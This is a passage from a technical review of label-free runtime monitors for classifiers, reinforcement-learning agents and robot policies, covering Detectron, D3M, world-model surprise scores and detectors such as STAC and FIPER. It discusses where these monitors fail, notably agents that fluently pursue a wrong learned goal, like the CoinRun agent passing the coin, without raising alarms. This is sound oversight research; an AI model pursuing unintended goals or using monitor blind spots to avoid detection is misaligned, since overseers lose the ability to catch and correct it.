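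Agreeing on a training example earns a reward of 1, and disagreeing on one of the m new inputs earns 1/(m + 1). With 50 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them earns 50/51, less than a single agreement on the training data, so fitting the training data always takes priority. Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to contradict. Its disagreement rate is the share of the batch that at least one classifier contradicts.

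To set the threshold, the developers repeat the whole procedure 100 times on held-out batches from the training distribution. An alarm goes off if the disagreement rate on the new batch exceeds 95% of these rates, which gives a false-positive rate of about 5% on unchanged data. A second version of Detectron uses the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction instead of the disagreement rate.

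The theorem behind Detectron considers a classifier that agrees with the deployed one on the training data and contradicts it on the new batch. If this classifier is likely enough to disagree with the deployed one more often on further new inputs than on further inputs of the old kind, the distribution of inputs must have changed. For ten inputs of each kind, a probability above 0.41 is enough. The theorem does not prove that the predictions have become worse, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

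*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) makes the approach less demanding with a monitor called D3M. Detectron has to keep the training data and train new classifiers for every batch, which can be impractical or conflict with privacy rules. D3M trains the classifier once, with a last layer that represents a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. The average over this range gives the normal prediction. To monitor a batch, D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from the range, counts how often each set disagrees with the normal predictions, and keeps the highest rate.

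Suppose a batch contains 20 patients, and three sets of alternative predictions disagree with the normal ones on 1, 2 and 4 of them. The highest disagreement rate is 4/20, or 20%. The alarm goes off if the developers accept a 10% false-positive rate and 90% of held-out batches from the training distribution had a highest rate below 15%.

Both teams tested their monitors on heart disease data from different hospitals, on CIFAR-10.1 (a newer set of photographs made to resemble a standard one) and on Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals). The classifiers performed worse on the new data in all three cases, so a good monitor should raise an alarm. The table gives true-positive rates for batches of 10 and 50 inputs:

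| Monitor | Heart disease (10 / 50) | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 50) | Camelyon17 (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 13% / 64% | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45% / 100% | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

Training classifiers to disagree helps most with small batches and large changes, as on Camelyon17. D3M's results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 on the heart disease data. The comparison also probably favors D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed it a false-positive rate of 10%, while their figures for the other monitors match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%.

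For practitioners, D3M's most useful result is that it raised few false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then followed its performance in half-year steps. The patient data changed over time, but the predictions hardly got worse. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while monitors that only measured changes in the data often did. When they trained a classifier on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, the predictions did get worse, and D3M raised the alarm more often as the share of older patients grew.

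### What the guarantees require

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealized D3M that can search through every classifier of a given type. The proofs cover classification into two classes and assume that the inputs in a batch are independent. To connect disagreement with errors, they also assume that each input has the same correct answer before and after the change, and that the rule giving the correct answers is among the classifiers searched. This last assumption corresponds to having the intended goal among the reward models.

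Under these conditions, the false-positive rate exceeds the chosen level α by at most a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. Detection depends on how much the deployed classifier can disagree with classifiers that are at least as accurate on the training distribution. Let ε_p be the largest such disagreement on the training distribution and ε_q the largest on the new data. If ε_q is greater than ε_p, a large enough batch reveals the harmful change with high probability. Otherwise, the detection rate is only on the order of α, however many inputs arrive.

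The monitor can therefore miss a mediocre classifier's decline. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of the training distribution. Another classifier with the same error rate may make its mistakes on different inputs, so the two can disagree on 20% of the distribution, and ε_p can be as high as 0.2. If the first classifier's error rate then rises to 15% on new data and no alternative disagrees with it on more than 15% of that data, the monitor raises no alarm.

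Other label-free monitors also rely on assumptions about the deployed model. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the unknown errors with estimates from another model and calibrates the alarm threshold to limit false alarms from imperfect estimates. According to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), purely unlabeled methods can guarantee a low false-positive rate only by assuming something about how well the deployed model's stated confidence matches its accuracy (its calibration). That paper adds a small number of true labels to obtain a guarantee without such assumptions. For an agent, a true label would be someone's verdict on whether it did the right thing.

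### From classifiers to agents

No published work seems to have extended these guarantees to the goals of agents. The closest is *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), which presents a monitor for robots that perform a task repeatedly. The monitor uses running scores called martingales. These do not rise on average while the inputs follow the recorded pattern, so a large rise is evidence of a change. The monitor runs several scores at once on different parts of the system, such as its intermediate results and final action, to help engineers find the part that is behaving abnormally. The method detects distribution shift, so it would not flag a robot that pursues the wrong goal in familiar conditions.

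One obstacle is that an agent's inputs are not independent. Fifty consecutive frames of a CoinRun level show nearly the same scene, so they contain much less information than data from 50 separate patients. The agent's moves also influence what it sees next. Treating each episode as a single input would bring the inputs closer to independence, but a monitor that needs a batch of 10 to 50 inputs would then need 10 to 50 episodes to produce a result. That delay may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but not for an agent that could do serious damage in its first episode.

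When two classifiers give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, but two policies that choose different actions may be taking different routes to the same goal. A disagreement monitor for agents would therefore work better if it compared reward models or destinations instead of single moves.

D3M has another problem with agents like the one in CoinRun, because all of its alternative predictions use the same features and differ only in the last layer. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the agent's final features leave out the coin, no set of last-layer weights can produce a policy that turns back for it, and D3M would miss the failure. Detectron retrains whole networks, so it could learn to respond to the coin if its disagreement training included pictures of displaced coins.

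Covariate shift describes CoinRun reasonably well, because the designers always wanted the coin and only its position changed. It does not cover a misspecified reward, such as the approval given to the hovering claw, because every model that fits the faulty labels may share the mistake. It also does not cover users who change their minds, because the correct behavior in the same situation then changes.

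Nguyen and colleagues note on their project page that D3M does not yet work for classifiers built by prompting a language model, because the method needs its special last layer. Most language-model agents get their tasks through prompts, so a similar monitor for them would need another source of alternative predictions.

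## Simulation experiments: prediction errors of a world model

Most of the detectors tried in CoinRun examined the agent's own outputs. A world model predicts what should follow each action, so a monitor can use it to check the environment instead. When the predictions start to fail, the environment probably no longer looks or behaves as it did in training.

Many of the experiments use world models from the Dreamer family. These models compress each picture into a short code called a latent state, z. At every step, the model

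1. updates its history h, a running summary of earlier latent states and actions,
2. predicts the current latent state from the history alone, which gives the prior, p(z | h),
3. receives the new picture x and infers the latent state again, which gives the posterior, p(z | h, x).

Other parts of the model turn latent states back into pictures and predict the reward. Training pulls the prior toward the posterior, so in familiar surroundings a new picture should barely change the model's estimate of the latent state.

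### Three surprise scores

The simplest score is the prediction error, the distance between what the model predicted and what arrived. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) uses this score and warns that noisy or distracting observations can make it large on their own. Another score is −log p, the negative log-likelihood of the observation. The third, called Bayesian surprise, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior. It measures how far the new picture moves the model's estimate of the latent state:

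KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)].

Suppose a robot pushes a door. Its world model gives a 90% chance that the door swings open to 90 degrees and a 10% chance that it stays shut, so the expected angle is 81 degrees. A hinge sensor reports the angle, and a dusty camera shows the door. If the door stays shut, the picture raises the probability of "shut" to 95%. If it opens, the picture raises the probability of "open" to 99%.

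| Score | Door stays shut | Door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 81 degrees | 9 degrees |
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Bayesian surprise | 2.0 | 0.07 |

The size of a prediction error depends on the units and on how predictable the quantity is. If a model also predicts its margin of error, dividing each error by that margin corrects for both. An error of 3 centimeters then counts for more when the predicted margin is 1 centimeter than when it is 10.

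### Detecting changes in games

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, developed an alarm that needs no hand-picked threshold. The work first appeared in 2023 and uses DreamerV2, a world model from 2021. The alarm goes off when Bayesian surprise exceeds a limit that the model computes afresh at each step:

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)].

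Here h₀ is an empty history. The first term compares the posterior with a guess made without the history or the picture, and the second compares it with an inference from the picture alone. The limit is therefore high when the picture is informative by itself. In familiar surroundings, the model should predict the latent state from the history well enough to keep surprise below the limit.

In the door example, suppose the guess without any information gives each outcome 50%, and the guess from the picture alone gives 90% to whichever outcome it shows. If the door stays shut, the limit is 0.48 (0.49 − 0.02, with both terms rounded), and the surprise of 2.0 is above it, so the alarm goes off. If the door opens, the limit is about 0.57 and the surprise is only 0.07. But the model already predicted that the door sticks one time in ten, so the alarm would also go off on one push in ten in an unchanged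 building, which shows that doing without a threshold does not guarantee a low false-positive rate.

The measured rates were low, however. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world with a locked door, four Atari games and four simulated bodies, then changed something during each test episode. In the unchanged environments, the false-positive rate was at most 1%. RIQN, an older detector that predicts each feature of the observation separately, averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the simulated bodies. The new alarm's delay varied widely with the type of change:

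| Change | Average delay in steps | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars turn black | at most 0.01 | at least 0.99 |
| Freeway: cars become invisible | at most 0.01 | at least 0.99 |
| Kangaroo: the monkeys disappear | 0.96 | at least 0.99 |
| Kangaroo: the agent suddenly moves to another floor | 9.9 | 0.79 |
| Boxing: one of the agent's arms stops working | 52.6 | 0.71 |
| Four-legged body: much stiffer joints | 112.9 | 0.51 |

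In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. Painting the cars black leaves the task unchanged, while making them invisible makes it much harder, but the alarm responded equally fast to both. It also responded quickly when the enemy monkeys disappeared, which made the game easier. The stiff joints directly affected the body's movement, but there the score was no better than guessing. High surprise thus indicated visible changes more reliably than harmful ones.

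In a small test closer to the question of goal failure, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal square in the grid world, so that reaching it no longer completed the task, and counted only contact with this fake goal as novel. The alarm's accuracy was 49%. It often went off when the agent saw the back of the door, because in training the agent had always walked from left to right without needing to look back. Training from both sides of the door raised the accuracy to 91%. A world model trained alongside a policy learns mainly from the places that policy visits, so it can make large prediction errors in ordinary places that the agent used to avoid.

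The test also suggests that in CoinRun, a world model trained on ordinary levels might predict that the level ends at the far wall and make a large error when the level continues. Like most of the agent's requests for help, an alarm based on that error would come too late.

World-model errors may also be a poor measure of the agent's confidence. Zollicoffer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between surprise and the policy's entropy. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) nevertheless assumes that a policy is unsure wherever its world model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data. The robot study also tracks the error in predicted reward, which could expose an agent that reaches the wall and earns nothing. But a monitor can compute that error only if the true reward arrives.

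### Faults that one-step predictions miss

Researchers often test novelty detectors by adding random noise that is independent at each step. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes the problem look easier than it is. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, distorts every picture in a similar way, so the errors are correlated over time.

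Suppose a distance sensor on a stationary robot is always wrong by 1 centimeter, at random in either direction, and the true distance is 100 centimeters. A world model trained on these readings can do no better than predict 100. Then the sensor sticks and reads 101 every time. Each reading still differs from the prediction by exactly 1 centimeter, so a detector that uses only the size of each error misses the fault. But the average of ten readings moves from about 100 to 101 centimeters.

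Nasvytis and colleagues built tests on this principle. Their noise follows an autoregressive process, in which each value depends on an earlier one:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where ε is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the previous value carries over. In a second version, the value depends on the one two steps back. The agents trained with uncorrelated noise. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated while its overall magnitude stayed the same. The researchers applied it to a plain time series, to the agent's observations and to the state of the environment itself. In the last two cases they used simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

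They compared two detectors, PEDM and their own, DEXTER. PEDM uses an ensemble of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the prediction error as its score. DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics over the last ten steps, without predicting anything, and passes them to isolation forests. These split the data at random and give a high score to points that a few splits can separate from the rest.

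| Test | PEDM, area under the curve | DEXTER, area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Time series, one-step correlation | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Time series, two-step correlation | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Pole balancing, strong observation noise, one-step | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Pole balancing, strong observation noise, two-step | 0.55 | 0.90 |

To turn the scores into an alarm, they added up small deviations over time by a method called CUSUM:

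Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā).

A is the current anomaly score and Ā is its average in normal operation. If Ā is 0.4 and a fault raises A to 0.5, S grows by 0.1 per step and reaches a threshold of 2 after 20 steps. With the threshold set so that 1% of normal episodes trigger a false alarm, DEXTER took about 20 steps to detect the one-step correlation in the time series. PEDM with the same rule did not detect it before the episode ended.

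The ranking reversed for large, sudden changes. When a strong force pushed the cart, PEDM raised an alarm after 1.1 steps on average, while DEXTER never raised one. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two approaches.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, found that even DEXTER was more complicated than necessary. It replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two: the average over the last ten steps, and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones. Both would respond to the stuck sensor, because the average shifts and the readings become identical. The paper reports that this detector beat PEDM in all 24 tests with correlated noise, but its own results show PEDM ahead in one of them, 0.87 to 0.82. The detector took about two seconds to train, compared with four minutes for PEDM.

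### Using surprise to act

More recent studies use surprise both to raise alarms and to improve an agent's decisions. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) added noise to the sensors of simulated cars and robots and found that Bayesian surprise grew with the intensity of the noise. The driving task stayed the same. For agents with several sensors, their method searches for a combination of sensors that gives low surprise and ignores the rest. This kept driving scores higher as sensors failed.

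One experiment on agents with a single camera compared two ways to reject corrupted pictures, Bayesian surprise and a classifier trained to recognize Gaussian noise. With three quarters of the pictures corrupted, the classifier achieved a driving score of 572 on Gaussian noise, against 242 for surprise. On glare, which the classifier was not trained on, it scored −578 and surprise scored 100. The scores varied a lot between runs, but they illustrate why a signal that needs no examples of the fault can be useful.

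Ignoring surprising observations could be risky when a goal has moved, though. If an agent sees a coin in an unexpected place but rejects that observation and continues from its own predictions, it will head for the usual place. The main experiments corrupted sensors but did not move goals. A side experiment in the survival game Crafter included real changes to the game, such as cows that attack like zombies, but the task was still to survive.

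Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, instead use novelty before the agent acts. A planner imagines many sequences of actions and gives each a cost:

total cost = distance from the goal picture + w × novelty of the predicted states.

A separate network scores novelty by its error in reconstructing each predicted state, which is larger for states unlike its training data. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the penalty reduced the final distance from the goal from 9.23 to 5.37 for cloth, from 1.39 to 1.01 for rope and from 0.39 to 0.36 for small particles. These are averages over only five scenes, using the best weight w for each task, but a single weight of 0.25 also beat no penalty on all three. Larger weights often gave worse results, and the researchers suspect that the penalty then outweighed the goal.

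If someone supplied the wrong goal picture, the penalty would help the robot reach the wrong arrangement more reliably.

A planner can also miss danger because its world model's predictions change too little when the action changes. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on a simulated vehicle's collision-free trips. Near an obstacle, the data contained only the few steering choices that avoided it, and the model learned to predict nearly the same result for other choices. Its predictions therefore looked familiar even when they were badly wrong, and one common novelty score stayed below the alarm threshold on average for every steering change tested. A monitor that waits for the next observation could detect the large error, but only after the vehicle has turned.

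### When prediction error misleads

The size of a prediction error is also a poor guide to its effect on decisions. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) started simulated tasks repeatedly from the same state and tried 300 action sequences each time. They split the model's error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differed between them. If a model predicts that every possible push will leave an object 10 centimeters too far left, the common error is large, but the model may still identify the best push. An error of 1 centimeter can matter more if it reverses the ranking of two pushes.

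The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the smaller part improved the ranking of the sequences more than correcting only the larger one.

Very low error can even be a sign of failure. When Min and colleagues removed a safeguard that keeps latent states distinct, prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but the agent's success rate also fell on every task. A model that maps every image to almost the same latent state has little to predict, so its prediction error stays low. A milder form of this problem could occur in CoinRun if a world model's latent states left out the coin.

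### What surprise says about goals

Moving the coin changes few pixels and doesn't change how objects move, so it adds little to the world model's prediction error. Suppose a picture has 64 by 64 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the coin covers 25 of them. Even if the model gets all 25 completely wrong, they add only 25/4,096, or about 0.006, to the average error. A slight change in lighting that shifts every pixel by 0.02 produces an error more than three times as large. Once the coin is in view, the model can also predict how it will move across the screen as the character runs, so any extra error soon fades.

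Moving the goal causes high surprise if the model represents the goal's position explicitly, as with the star in the five-by-five grid. But the surprise would be the same whether the agent then walked to the star or to the usual corner.

The agent's choice of action adds no prediction error, because the world model takes the agent's actions as given. If the character runs past the coin, the model predicts that outcome, and the next image matches the prediction. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) monitored 240 runs of a real robotic crane with a world model that received the operator's commands. The system divided each prediction error by the size of error the model expected and also estimated properties such as motor strength. Using only cameras, it recognized collisions and weak motors 26% better than the strongest alternative.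 However, if the operator smoothly lowered the load in the wrong place and the crane moved as commanded, there would be no prediction error.

Surprise and goal can therefore combine in four ways:

| Surprise | Goal | Example | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Right | An ordinary episode | Tests for false alarms in unchanged environments |
| High | Right | The cars turn black, but the chicken still tries to cross | Nearly all tests with changed sensors, colors or physics |
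| High | Wrong | The star moves, and the agent walks to the usual corner | None; the disabled goal square comes closest |
| Low | Wrong | The agent runs past a small displaced coin | None |

Even the "right" entries involve an assumption, because the researchers did not check which goals their agents had learned. The experiments therefore give no true-positive rate for goal failure, and their areas under the curve measure only how well surprise distinguishes changed environments from unchanged ones.

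The last row also includes failures that involve no novelty at all, such as the hovering claw.

### Directing human checks

If goal failures cluster in new situations, a monitor could still use surprise to select episodes for human review. A displaced coin might also raise surprise when it first comes into view, early enough to redirect the agent.

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes a similar division of labor. When the system predicts an anomaly, it calls a person to watch the robot, and that person decides whether to take control. The robots later learn from these interventions.

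The benefit of checking surprising episodes first depends on what else causes surprise. Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes contain a goal failure and people have time to check 100 episodes. Checking at random finds one failure on average. If half of the failures are among the 1,000 most surprising episodes, checking 100 of those at random finds about five. But if a dirty lens makes 1,000 harmless episodes the most surprising, the checks find none.

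Human help can also add novelty. Danesh and colleagues point out that an expert who was absent during training changes the situations an agent meets. A takeover might therefore lead to more surprise and further requests for attention that are unrelated to the goal.

No published study appears to have measured how many goal failures people find when they use a world model's prediction errors to choose what to check. A useful test would run agents with known right and wrong goals on the same changed levels, then compare checks chosen by prediction error with an equal number chosen at random. The random comparison matters because, in CoinRun, asking for help at random did about as well as using the novelty detector Deep-SVDD.

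## Robot experiments: consistency of planned actions

Robotics researchers have tested runtime failure detectors unusually closely, partly because of how they train robots. Many robot policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task, and the policy learns to reproduce their movements. Such a policy receives no reward once deployed, and it usually has no critic whose value estimates a monitor could record. But a person can usually tell afterwards whether a towel is folded or a box is closed, so researchers can compare a detector's alarms with known outcomes.

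These outcomes depend partly on chance. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) studies a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For 39–60% of random seeds, three runs without intervention did not all end the same way. A robot that seems to recover because of an alarm might therefore have succeeded without it, and no early alarm can be right every time.

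### Comparing successive plans

Many of these policies predict a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, carry out the first few, and then predict a new sequence from the latest images. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out 4, the last 12 actions of the old plan cover the same time steps as the first 12 of the new one.

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used this overlap to build a detector called STAC, short for statistical temporal action consistency. It works as follows:

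1. Each time the robot plans, sample a batch of 32 or 256 possible plans from the policy.
2. Measure the distance between the old batch and the new one over the moments they share.
3. Add this distance to a running total.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

The detector compares batches because a policy may have several good options. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, two plans drawn at random may differ completely even though nothing is wrong. One of the distances that Agia and colleagues used is the maximum mean discrepancy,

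D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are plans from the old batch, b and b′ are plans from the new one, and k measures how similar two plans are. Suppose that k is 1 for plans that pass the obstacle on the same side and 0 otherwise. If both batches are evenly split between left and right, D = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If every old plan goes left and every new plan goes right, D = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A robot that keeps changing its mind adds 2 to the total each time. But if the old batch is evenly split and every new plan goes left, D = 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, although the robot has merely made a choice.

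Agia and colleagues expect failing policies to be less consistent because each plan depends on an implicit prediction of what the robot will see next. In unfamiliar conditions that prediction may be wrong, and the next plan then changes. STAC therefore resembles a world model's surprise scores, but it needs no separate model. It compares a policy's plan with the one the policy makes a moment later, unlike the actor-critic check, which compares two parts of an agent.

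### Erratic and confident failures

The tests included pushing a T-shaped block, closing a box with two robot arms, covering an object with a blanket and, on a real robot, pushing a chair under a table. Agia and colleagues caused failures by changing the sizes or positions of the objects. When they changed the box's dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. STAC detected 99% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 7% of the successes. Three detectors that measured the novelty of the robot's observations raised an alarm in every successful run as well. In this task, consistency was a much better guide to failure than novelty.

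STAC did far worse when the changes mostly led to confident failures, in which the robot stalled, drifted away or kept to a bad plan. It detected only 44% of these. Agia and colleagues therefore added a second detector, a general-purpose vision-language model (GPT-4o or Claude) that checks the robot's progress. It takes a description of the task, a video of the run so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies whether the robot is failing. The two detectors together caught 93% of the failures, but the false-positive rate rose by 7 percentage points.

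GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough for a stalled robot. It also needed the video; when it received only a single image in the box task, it classified every run as a failure.

The chair test comprised ten successful and ten failed runs:

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
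| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Vision-language judge | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

The judge has information about the designers' intention that STAC lacks. Its task description for the chair specifies that the chair should move in a fairly straight line and end up with its seat under the table. A robot that smoothly pushed the chair against the wall would violate this description even if its plans were consistent.

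Most of the confident failures that Agia and colleagues describe are still capability failures, since a robot that stalls is not competently pursuing any goal. They mention a policy that confidently places an object in the wrong location but do not report a separate detection rate for such cases.

### Setting thresholds from successful runs

STAC sets its threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recorded scores to limit the false-positive rate. Suppose a developer has 19 successful runs and tolerates false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The developer gives each run one score, such as its final STAC total, sorts the scores and uses the 18th smallest as the threshold, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.

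If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2/20, or 10%, probability. For a detector that does not add up its scores, the developer would use the highest score in each run. In both cases the 10% applies to the whole run, not to each step.

The 10% false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the developer might have recorded. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low, and there is about an 8% chance that the real rate exceeds 20%. A small set also limits how low a rate the method can guarantee. Agia and colleagues calibrated the chair test on ten runs, so even with the highest of the ten scores as the threshold, the method can only guarantee a rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%. Guaranteeing at most 5% requires at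 least 19 runs.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Limiting the share of missed failures in the same way would require recorded failures that resemble future ones.

It also assumes that new successes resemble the old ones. A robot that folds a crumpled towel slowly but correctly may score higher than any run in the calibration set, which would trigger a false alarm. Such changes in conditions are common in deployment, and a monitor is most needed when they occur.

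### Learning from successes alone

Collecting failed runs can be expensive and dangerous. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared detectors trained only on successful runs. The most reliable one uses a network trained to transform observations from those runs into random noise centered on zero. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up far from zero, and the squared distance from zero is the failure score. The alarm threshold changes over the run to match the scores typical of successful runs at each point, so a score that is normal during a difficult grasp can raise an alarm when the arm is only moving.

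The simulated tasks included putting a square on a peg and passing a hammer from one arm to another. In some tests, the camera shifted by 10 centimeters partway through. The real robots had to fold a towel and wipe up a spill. Xu and colleagues pulled the towel away during folding, crumpled it beforehand or replaced it with one of a new color.

The best detector in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that raised an alarm and the share of successes that did not, so guessing gives 50%. A company has to choose its detector before it knows which will be best, so it should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The alarms often coincided with visible events, such as the square slipping from the gripper. That is early enough to stop the robot, but the detectors were catching failures in progress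 rather than predicting them.

On the real robots, most detectors got worse when successful runs in changed conditions differed from the familiar ones used to set the thresholds. Some raised alarms in nearly every successful run. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but someone then has to judge which runs succeeded there before the monitor can be trusted. Xu and colleagues add that many of the successes in the changed conditions were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures.

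In the same study, STAC usually raised its alarm only after a typical successful run would have ended. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), offers an explanation. STAC's total can only grow, and failed runs often continue until the time limit. Suppose every step adds 1 to the total, successful runs take about 20 steps and the threshold is 25. Any run that reaches step 26 then triggers an alarm, even if its plans are as consistent as usual. A simple timer would do the same, so studies of such detectors should include one for comparison.

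FIPER, a system by Römer and colleagues, instead adds up scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if two signals are high at once. The first is how unfamiliar recent observations are, as represented by the policy's own image-processing network. The second is the entropy of the planned positions, estimated by dividing space into bins and counting how many sampled plans fall into each. If a robot can pick up any of three blocks, its plans may lie far apart and still fill only three bins, with an entropy of ln 3, or 1.1. Plans spread evenly over ten bins have an entropy of 2.3, even if the bins are close together. Entropy therefore separates a choice among clear options from general uncertainty better than variance does.

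FIPER was tested on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped block, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 68% for STAC and 69% for the noise-based detector of Xu and colleagues. Its correct alarms came after 30% of the maximum run time on average, compared with 42% for STAC and 35% for the noise-based detector.

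This early warning came with many false alarms, and it used a threshold without a conformal guarantee. That threshold looks at each moment separately, so false alarms can accumulate over a run. Römer and colleagues also tried one that limits the rate for whole runs:

| FIPER's threshold | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm | Average alarm time, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
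| Separate for each moment, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Band for the whole run, with guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |

Even with the second threshold, the false alarm rate exceeded the researchers' targets of 1–10%. A likely reason is that the tests included successes in changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover.

The sorting task is the most similar to CoinRun, because the researchers moved the boxes that the robot had to push the blocks into. FIPER's accuracy was lowest on this task, at 66%, and highest on the chair task, at 96%. The scores don't show whether the robot ever pushed the blocks neatly to where the boxes used to be.

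### Cheaper checks and labeled failures

Sampling 256 plans at every step is slow. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC and at most 0.04 seconds for their own detector. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) compare only two plans, the one the robot was following and the one that replaces it. They divide the difference by the distance the new plan covers, because small errors matter more in slow, precise work. A mismatch of 3 centimeters counts as 1.5 when the new plan covers 2 centimeters and as 0.1 when it covers 30. They then average over recent steps so that one sensible change of plan doesn't raise an alarm.

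On six real tasks with two policies each, this check separated failures from successes better than STAC in 9 of the 12 combinations. It worked best when failing robots made jerky movements. A second check, which measures how far the policy's internal features lie from those in its training data, did better when robots retried the same action endlessly or fell back on a default movement. Together the two checks added at most 3 milliseconds to each planning step. Seligmann and colleagues measured detection times relative to the end of the run, because marking the exact moment of failure is largely arbitrary when a robot can try again.

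Other detectors learn from failures. An earlier method, SAFE, uses runs that people have labeled as successes or failures to train a small network that predicts from a policy's internal features whether a run will fail. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) extended SAFE with labeled runs in deliberately changed conditions, such as added clutter or reworded instructions. For a real robot controlled by the policy π0, the training set grew from 17 successes and 27 failures to 23 successes and 53 failures.

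SAFECAST had a higher F1 score than SAFE with both policies tested in simulation and both tested on a real robot. F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate, and is high only if both are. With π0 on the real robot, SAFECAST raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but most runs were failures, and a rule that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. With the other policy on the real robot, SAFECAST scored 0.81, and the same rule would have scored 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

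The detectors so far differ in the data they need and in what these data convey about the intended task:

| Detector | Data needed in advance | Labeled failures? | Information about the intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC (Agia and colleagues) | Successful runs | No | Only what successful runs looked like |
| Vision-language judge (Agia and colleagues) | A task description | No | The description |
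| Noise-based detector (Xu and colleagues) | Successful runs | No | Only what successful runs looked like |
| FIPER (Römer and colleagues) | Successful runs | No | Only what successful runs looked like |
| VLA-FAIL (Seligmann and colleagues) | The policy's training data and successful runs | No | Only what successful runs looked like |
| SAFECAST (Rajaprakash and colleagues) | Successful and failed runs | Yes | The labels |

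The successful runs used for calibration can be consistent with more than one goal, just as the training data was. If the mug was always on the left in those runs, a robot that reaches left looks normal even when the mug is somewhere else.

### Fluent work on the wrong task

A policy that hesitates or plans erratically has probably lost its competence. But a robot with the wrong goal can plan perfectly consistently, as the CoinRun agent probably would have while running past the coin. Seligmann and colleagues state this limit of their own method, which can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

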